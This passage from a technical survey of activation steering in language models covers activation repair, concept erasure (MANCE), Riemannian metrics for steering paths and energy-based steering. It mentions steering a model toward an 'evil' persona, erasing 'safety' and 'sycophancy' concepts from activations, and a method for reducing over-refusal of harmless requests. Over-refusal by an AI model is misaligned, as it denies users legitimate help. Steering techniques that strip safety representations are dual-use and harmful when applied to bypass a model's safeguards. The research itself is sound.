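Repairing steered activations made the text more fluent for the same strength of the intended concept. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. This is some of the best evidence that unnatural activations cause unnatural text, since the repair changes only the activations. The results also suggest that smaller departures from natural activations often do little visible harm. But the repair has limits. When a Llama model was steered towards an "evil"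 persona, a strength of 3 with repair gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it, only 34 out of 100.

GLP was not designed to assign each activation an energy, but Luo and colleagues suggest that its prediction error might flag unusual activations, an idea they leave to future work. An experimenter would add noise to a steered activation many times, average GLP's errors, and compare the result with errors for natural activations. The comparison is necessary because even natural activations produce some error. Very low errors would also be suspicious, because an activation, like a repetitive text, could be easy to predict without being typical.

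### Edits that follow the natural activations

Another approach keeps an edit close to natural activations from the start. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) apply it to concept erasure, which removes one kind of information from activations while preserving the rest. For example, an edit might remove a person's gender from the activations for a biography but keep their profession. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar hypothesize that if two edits remove a concept equally well, the one that stays among natural activations will do less damage to other information.

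MANCE trains a classifier to predict the unwanted concept and finds the direction each activation would have to move to change the prediction. It keeps only the part of this direction along which the activation's nearest natural neighbours vary, giving more weight to directions in which they vary more. Each step is at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. MANCE repeats this many times and retrains the classifier every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious traces of a concept may leave subtler ones.

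Avitan and colleagues measured what remained by training a new classifier on the edited activations and recording how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label. They tested 13 language models on three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), or 39 settings in total. LEACE, a standard linear method, left an average excess of 19.1 percentage points, and adding MANCE reduced it to 1.5 points. Both averages cover the 38 settings in which accuracy on the information to be preserved fell by no more than one point.

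They also compared their strongest version with one that moved activations in any direction.

| Largest allowed loss of other information | Excess accuracy, near natural activations | Excess accuracy, any direction | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 | 5.7 | 33 against 20 |
| 10 points | 0.0 | 9.8 | 39 against 33 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of following natural activations, because the unrestricted version also lacks the limit on step length. At each step, both versions subtract λ times an activation's component along the chosen direction. MANCE sets λ separately for each activation to keep the step within the limit, while the unrestricted version uses MANCE's average λ, 29.31, for every activation. Suppose two activations have components of 0.05 and 1, and the step limit for each is 1. MANCE would use λ = 20 for the first and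 λ = 1 for the second. Using the average, 10.5, for both would move the first by about 0.5 and the second by 10.5, more than ten times its limit. Some of the damage may therefore come from steps that are too long.

Many small steps can also lead away from natural activations. If natural activations formed a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the radius would end slightly outside it, and a hundred such steps would end 1.41 from the centre. MANCE finds new neighbours at each step, but its step limit grows with the distance to them, so it may take longer steps once an activation has drifted away. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their local estimate is less reliable where natural activations are sparse or strongly curved. They evaluate the method with classifiers trained on the edited activations, which shows what information survives in them but not what a language model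 would write if it continued from them.

### Natural activations in the wrong context

An activation can be natural in itself but unnatural for the prompt it appears in. Suppose an experimenter records the activation at the end of "What day is one day after Sunday?" and inserts it at the end of "What day is four days after Monday?". The inserted activation is real, so it passes every check against a general sample of activations. But the remaining layers still attend to the second question, whose answer is Friday and which would not normally produce a Monday activation.

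Naturalness then depends on the probability of the activation given its context. If the seven answers are equally common, activations for Monday make up a seventh of the total, so their surprisal is 1.9 nats. If activations for Monday follow only one in a million wordings of the second question, their surprisal in that context is 13.8 nats.

The same mismatch can occur within one activation. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations form a convex region, swapping coordinates between two of them can produce an activation outside that region, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Manifold steering makes a similar swap in the months and ages tasks, because it keeps part of the prompt's activation and replaces the rest. Each part may be natural, although the model never produces them together.

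GLP cannot detect when an activation doesn't fit its context, because it models each token position separately and receives no information about the prompt. Every activation in a sequence could score as natural under GLP even if the sequence made no sense as a whole. This might partly explain why the repaired "evil" text was still far from fluent, though strong steering could have damaged the text in other ways.

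Some transplants create combinations that could occur naturally. Askari and colleagues replaced LEHD's representation of the starting city with that of another city it had already visited. When the two cities lay in nearly opposite directions from the current one, the network tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse order, as a tour ending at the new starting point would. This is less surprising because the network receives only the starting city, the current city and the cities still to visit at each step. A tour that had begun at the other city and visited the same places would provide the same information. In the weekday transplant, by contrast, the model still has access to the original question.

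A control could separate the effect of a mismatch from that of a new answer. The experimenter would take the activation for "What day is two days after Wednesday?", whose answer is also Friday, and insert it into the question about four days after Monday. The next word should still be "Friday". If the later words or activations change as much as they do after the Monday transplant, the mismatch with the context is probably the cause.

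## Can an energy choose the steering path as well as score it?

Researchers can also use an energy before steering, to find a path that avoids implausible states. They define distance so that a step counts as longer where the energy is high, then look for the shortest path between the start and end points. Wurgaft and colleagues describe manifold steering this way. They take the idea from Bethune and colleagues, who used the energies of trained models to find paths between images.

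### From energy to distance

Suppose the natural states form a circle of radius 1, and a path has to lead from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The straight line through the centre has length 2 and the half-circle has length π ≈ 3.14, so the straight line is shorter by ordinary distance. Now suppose we multiply the length of each small step off the circle by √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and leave steps along the circle unchanged. The half-circle is then shorter, at 3.14 compared with about 63 for the straight line.

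Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a Riemannian metric. It gives each point h a matrix G(h), and the length of a path π is

L = ∫₀¹ √(π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t)) dt,

where π̇ is the velocity of the path. If G is the identity matrix I, this is ordinary length. If G is a number times I, the cost of each step grows with the square root of that number, which is why a factor of 1,000 makes steps 31.6 times as expensive. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under the chosen metric.

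In the circle example, any factor above 2.5 makes the half-circle the shorter path under G. Real natural states form a band rather than a perfect line, so the shortest path need not pass through the most natural states. Suppose the energy E is (r − 1)²/(2·0.1²) at distance r from the centre, and G is exp(E) times I. A long path around the ring then runs at a radius of about 0.98, because the slightly shorter inside route more than makes up for the slightly higher energy.

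### Three metrics for steering

Under the flat metric, G = I, steps of equal Euclidean size have the same length everywhere and in every direction. Geodesics are straight lines, so this metric corresponds to linear steering.

The density metric uses an energy E(h) of the activation h:

G(h) = (α e^(−E(h)) + β)^(−1) I.

The positive constants α and β set the range of the factor. Suppose a typical natural activation has energy 0, α is 0.999 and β is 0.001. The factor is then 1 at that activation, about 20 at an energy of 3 nats and about 520 at 7 nats, and it never exceeds 1,000. Changing α can offset a constant added to every energy, but not a change of scale. Doubling all the energies would raise the factor for the activation originally at 3 nats from about 20 to almost 290, which could change the shortest path.

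The pullback metric measures a step by its effect on the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI.

The matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation, and g measures the size of an output change, for example by Hellinger distance. A small step that changes the output by a Hellinger distance of 0.03 gets a penalty of about 0.03, whatever its length in activation space. The small constant ε gives a slight penalty to steps that leave the output unchanged.

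Unlike the density metric, the pullback metric contains no energy. It measures how much the output changes, not whether the output is natural. In the toy week, going from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday covers a Hellinger distance of about 2.4, while the most direct route through mixtures of Monday and Thursday covers only 1.1. If the path may pass through any output, the shortest path under the pullback metric therefore runs through the unnatural mixtures. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by defining g only on the behaviour manifold, so the outputs have to follow the curve.

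Oozeer and colleagues regard the pullback metric as the principled choice, but their learned path skipped most of the ages in between. This may be because they did not confine the outputs to a curve.

*FishBack* (2026) uses a pullback metric to choose a single steering step, aiming to strengthen one concept while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. It measures changes in the next-token distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a linear classifier's score for the concept rises fastest in direction q, the best step under a metric M is proportional to M⁻¹q. Ordinary additive steering is the special case M = I.

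Suppose q = (1, 1) and M is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, so that changes to the second coordinate disturb the output far more than changes to the first. The additive step (1, 1) raises the score by 2, with a squared disturbance of 101. The step (1.98, 0.02) raises the score by the same amount, with a squared disturbance of about 4. The second step disturbs the output less, but the calculation doesn't measure whether the new state is plausible.

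*Curveball Steering* (2026) learns a metric from the activations. It trains a group of variational autoencoders (networks that compress each activation into a shorter code and rebuild it) and measures the length of paths through the rebuilt activations. In many regions these lengths differ greatly from straight-line distances, which is evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface. Testing whether following that surface improves the outputs requires a separate experiment.

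### Paths from trained energies

Bethune and colleagues turn a trained model's energy into two metrics. One is the density metric above. The other, (αE + β)I, uses the energy directly, so the factor αE + β keeps rising with the energy instead of levelling off. They choose α and β so that this factor is about 1 at training examples and 1,000 at the midpoints of straight lines between pairs of them.

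This calibration assumes that midpoints have higher energies than examples, which isn't always true. Consider a bell-shaped cloud with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The energy of a point is half its squared distance from the centre, up to a constant. A typical example has an energy of about 512, while the midpoint of two examples has an energy of about 256, because averaging cancels much of the random variation. For the metric (αE + β)I, the calibration would then make α negative and αE + β negative for about half the examples, which is meaningless for a metric. The method needs data with enough structure for a trained model to give midpoints higher energies than examples.

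To find the paths, Bethune and colleagues train a network φ that bends the straight line:

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ + 2t(1 − t)φ(x₀, x₁, t).

The last term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the path's endpoints stay fixed. Training one network to connect many random pairs avoids a new search for each pair.

They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- **Semicircle:** points in two dimensions around a semicircle, for which they know the true density and can calculate the correct paths.
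- **Characters:** images of seven letters and digits at different angles, each compressed to 64 numbers. The ideal path between two angles is a smooth rotation.
- **Animals:** photographs of cats and dogs, each compressed to 1,024 numbers. No one knows the ideal path from a cat to a dog.

The table compares the two energy-based metrics with two older kernel-based metrics and with simple interpolation. Lower numbers are better in every column.

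| Method | Semicircle: error against the correct path | Characters: distance from nearest example | Animals: Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | not reported | 2.96 | 42.47 |
| Spherical interpolation | not reported | not reported | 32.67 |
| Local kernel metric | 0.38 | 0.66 | 39.17 |
| Metric with a limited number of bumps | 0.39 | 0.36 | 37.98 |
| Energy metric, (αE + β)I | 0.12 | 0.11 | 20.79 |
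| Density metric, (αe^(−E) + β)^(−1)I | 0.10 | 0.14 | 16.47 |

The energy-based metrics have a clear advantage in all three columns, but not on every measure. When the points were denser near the middle of the semicircle, paths from both energy-based metrics had an average probability score of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for the local kernel metric, a difference well within the margin of error.

Spherical interpolation, which doesn't require an energy, alone provides more than a third of the improvement on animals from 42.47 to 16.47. The compressed images are vectors with lengths close to √1,024 = 32, and a straight line between two of them passes through much shorter vectors. Spherical interpolation instead rotates one vector into the other, which keeps the length nearly constant.

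The Fréchet distance also compares sets of images without regard to their order along a path. A path that stayed at the cat for half the time and then jumped to the dog could score very well. Bethune and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether a path follows the shape of the data. The score for animals is therefore evidence that the images are plausible, while the rotating characters are better evidence that a path moves in an orderly way from start to end.

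Applying the method to language models would require a good energy for their activations. Training the energy on animal images was unstable until Bethune and colleagues added a second training objective, and it took six days on one graphics processor. They caution that errors in the energy, especially where examples are few, can distort the paths. Both of their metrics give a step from any point the same length in every direction, so they can't favour movement along the data over movement away from it except through the energies of nearby points.

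### The energy of a path

Instead of minimising the length of a path, Bethune and colleagues minimise what they call its kinetic energy,

½ ∫₀¹ π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t) dt.

Kinetic energy is named after the energy of a moving particle. It is a property of a whole path, while E(h) is a property of one state. In the circle example, the half-circle has a kinetic energy of π²/2 ≈ 4.9 at constant speed, and the straight line has 2,000. If a particle covers three-quarters of the half-circle in the first half of the time, the length is still 3.14 but the kinetic energy rises to 6.2. Minimising kinetic energy therefore finds a shortest path and makes the speed constant.

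Constant speed here means covering equal weighted distance per unit of time, rather than equal distance, with the weights set by the energy metric. Suppose a path covers one unit of distance where the weight is 1, then another where the weight is 3. A quarter of its waypoints fall in the first unit and three-quarters in the second. Bethune and colleagues saw this effect when most of their characters were nearly upright. Under the energy metric, the paths rotated faster near the upright position.

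The uneven spacing would affect the trajectory energy E_BC, which adds up distances over waypoints. In the example above, suppose the outputs lie 0.01 nats from the behaviour curve in the low-cost part and 0.20 nats in the high-cost part. The average is 0.105 nats with waypoints evenly spaced by distance and about 0.15 nats with waypoints evenly spaced by cost, even though the model passes through the same states. Steering methods compared by E_BC should therefore all use the same spacing rule.

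Bethune and colleagues show that, for a metric equal to 1/p times I and with time suitably rescaled, a particle on a geodesic always accelerates towards lower probability. This means it accelerates towards higher energy, unlike a ball rolling downhill. On a ring of natural states, the acceleration points to the empty centre and keeps the particle following the ring, much as gravity keeps a satellite in orbit.

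### Steering without a density

Wurgaft and colleagues equate manifold steering with the density metric, but they steered along a spline through the average activations, without estimating a density of activations or calculating a geodesic from one. The spline would be close to a geodesic if natural activations filled a narrow, even band around it, but Gupta and colleagues found separate clusters.

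Gaps between clusters can make the density metric favour the straight line. Suppose all the natural weekday activations lie in seven small discs evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The metric weights steps by a factor of 1 inside a disc and 1,000 elsewhere.

| Radius of each disc | Cost of the straight line from Monday to Thursday | Cost through Tuesday and Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 | 64 |
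| 0.2 | 49 | 46 |

With the smaller discs, the straight line is shorter under the density metric because the route through the other days crosses more empty space in total. With the larger discs, the route through the other days is shorter because enough of it lies inside the discs to offset the detour. Real clusters have no sharp edges, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that an orderly path through the days need not be the shortest under this metric.

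The experiments with manifold steering therefore don't test the density metric. A direct test would train an energy on many activations from the task, calculate geodesics from it and steer along them. If the geodesics followed the spline, that would support the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues. If they cut across the circle, the spline's success would have to come from something other than density, such as the order in which it connects the days.

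### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse. They chose a path of natural outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether those activations followed the activation manifold.

For each pair of answers, the targets were 20 evenly spaced points on the behaviour curve. The activation path was a smooth curve through ten adjustable points, each defined by its coordinates on the first 32 of the task's 64 principal components. The rest of the activation kept the prompt's own values. The search minimised the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, averaged over 16 prompts whose correct answer was the starting answer.

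The search started from the straight line between the two average activations and used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients to choose better steps. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a penalty for activations whose norm, or length, departed from a steady change between the norms at the two ends.

Because the search minimises the distance from natural outputs, a low output energy would be no surprise. The informative question is where the activations went. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this as

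R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the waypoints to the manifold-steering path) / (sum of squared distances from the waypoints to their own average).

A value of 1 means that every waypoint lies on the manifold-steering path.

| Task | R², optimised path | R², straight line | Weight of norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | none |
| Months | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.0005 |
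| Letters | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Ages | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.001 |

The optimised paths are closer to the manifold in every task (p < 0.001). This is more convincing because the search started from a straight line and had to move away from it to produce natural outputs. But the match is far from exact, particularly for ages. On an ideal ring of seven days, a straight line would have an R² of about 0.92 between neighbouring days, 0.65 between days two apart and 0.19 between days three apart. Pairs could therefore differ widely even with an average of 0.77.

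The measure also does not detect some departures from the manifold. Before calculating R², Wurgaft and colleagues keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the manifold-steering path, so an optimised activation could move far in any other direction without lowering R². They also compare each waypoint with the nearest point on the path, so the waypoints need not progress along it in order. If half of them sat at the Monday average and half at the Thursday average, R² would be 1.

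Natural outputs don't determine a unique activation path. For weekdays, 20 targets with seven independent probabilities each give 140 conditions per prompt, while the path has 320 adjustable numbers. Using 16 prompts adds conditions, but many may be nearly redundant if the model responds similarly to each prompt. When several paths fit equally well, the result depends on where the search starts and how the optimiser updates the path. Gradients push an activation only in directions that affect the output, so in other directions the path tends to stay near the initial line.

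Other solutions are a problem in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues added the norm penalty to keep the search from drifting into a "high-norm shortcut basin", which suggests that activations with unusually large norms could also produce the target outputs. For the months of the year, the penalty may itself favour the expected answer. If norms are measured from the centre of the ring, the average activations all have similar norms, so a path that keeps its norm constant has to curve around the centre. The weekday experiment used no penalty, so its result is the cleanest evidence that natural outputs lead back to the activation manifold.

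Repeating the search from several random starting paths, with and without the penalty, would show how much the starting path and the penalty affect the result. If most searches ended near the manifold, requiring natural outputs would strongly constrain the activations. If they ended in different places with equally good outputs, the published match would depend heavily on the line used to start the search.

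The Mountain Car experiment removes this ambiguity, but only because its "output" is computed from distances between activations. An activation's distances to 128 points on the activation curve nearly determine its position, just as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map. The optimised paths lay 0.29 units from the curve on average, compared with 2.22 for straight lines and 0.20 for paths built to follow the curve.

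In this version, an energy-like function determined the target path. It gave each output p a penalty of exp(α·d_H(p, M_y)), where d_H is the output's Hellinger distance from the behaviour curve M_y and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, every output had the same penalty, so the target path was the most direct route through behaviour space, and the activations that reproduced it left the activation manifold. As α increased, the target path moved onto the behaviour curve and the activations moved back towards the manifold. The pullback therefore produced a natural path only when unnatural outputs had a higher penalty.

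### Energies for wanted behaviour

An energy can also steer a model towards behaviour its developers want, whether or not the model usually behaves that way. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) used one to stop models from refusing harmless requests, a method they call Energy Landscape Steering.

They first record a model's activations while it answers harmless and harmful requests. Activations count as desirable if the model helps with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, and as undesirable if it does the opposite. A program identifies refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". Every token in a response gets the same label, even if it has nothing to do with refusing.

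A small network then learns an energy E(h) for the activations at each layer. For one desirable activation h⁺ and several undesirable ones h⁻, the training loss is

−log [exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(−E(h⁻)/τ))],

where τ is a temperature. The loss falls as the desirable activation gets a lower energy than the others. During generation, the method takes one step down the slope of the energy at each selected layer, for every token:

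h_new = h − η∇E(h),

where η sets the strength of steering.

With ideal training, this energy equals −τ log(p_good/p_bad) plus a constant, where p_good and p_bad are the densities of desirable and undesirable activations, so it is not a negative log-density of natural activations. Suppose one activation has a density of 0.1 in both groups, and a second has a density of 10⁻⁶ among desirable activations and 10⁻⁹ among undesirable ones. At τ = 1, the second has an energy about 6.9 nats lower, although it is 100,000 times as rare among desirable activations.

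Moving downhill can therefore lead away from both desirable and undesirable natural activations. If desirable activations form a bell curve around 1 and undesirable ones a bell curve around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal energy is −2x plus a constant. Its slope is the same everywhere, so each step moves the activation by the same amount, as in ordinary additive steering. Because this energy has no minimum, repeated steps would carry the activation past 1 and keep going. Taking only one small step per token limits this drift.

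Jiang and colleagues tested the method on several models. The table shows percentages for two of them.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 2 7B, unsteered | Llama 2 7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered, ORB-H | 57.3 | 82.6 | 14.8 | 78.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 85.2 | 97.6 | 13.6 | 72.0 |
| Harmful requests answered, JBB | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
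| Harmful requests answered, second set | 10.7 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| General knowledge questions correct, MMLU | 68.1 | 68.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Mathematics problems correct, MATH | 31.8 | 31.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The steered models refused far fewer harmless requests, with little change in safety or accuracy. AdaSteer, another steering method, did nearly as well on harmless requests with Llama 3.1, answering 81.1% of them. But it also answered 13.5% of the harmful requests in the second set, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 27.8%. The main advantage of the learned energy was therefore fewer side effects.

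Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary prompts already having low energy, so that steering barely changes their activations. Low energy alone wouldn't make the change small, since the slope in the example with two bell curves is the same at every energy. The trained network would also have to be nearly flat around ordinary activations. Measuring the size of the steering step on ordinary prompts would test this explanation directly.

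These results don't show that the steered outputs are natural, because the benchmarks in the table don't measure repetition or fluency. Before steering, Llama 2 refused about 85% of the harmless requests in ORB-H, so an energy fitted to its ordinary outputs might penalise the helpful answers Jiang and colleagues wanted.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) similarly aims to move activations towards regions where desired behaviour is common and undesired behaviour is rare. Because the norms of activations at one layer vary little, it treats activations as points on a sphere and restores the original norm after steering. This stops activations from growing without limit, but an activation with its original norm can still point in an unnatural direction.

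A researcher who wanted both properties could add an energy for natural activations to one for desired behaviour. If natural activations follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their energy is ½x². Adding the −2x from the earlier example gives ½x² − 2x, which is lowest at x = 2, so downhill steps would eventually stop there. That point is still two standard deviations from the natural average. Halving the −2x term would move the minimum to x = 1 but weaken the push towards the desired behaviour.
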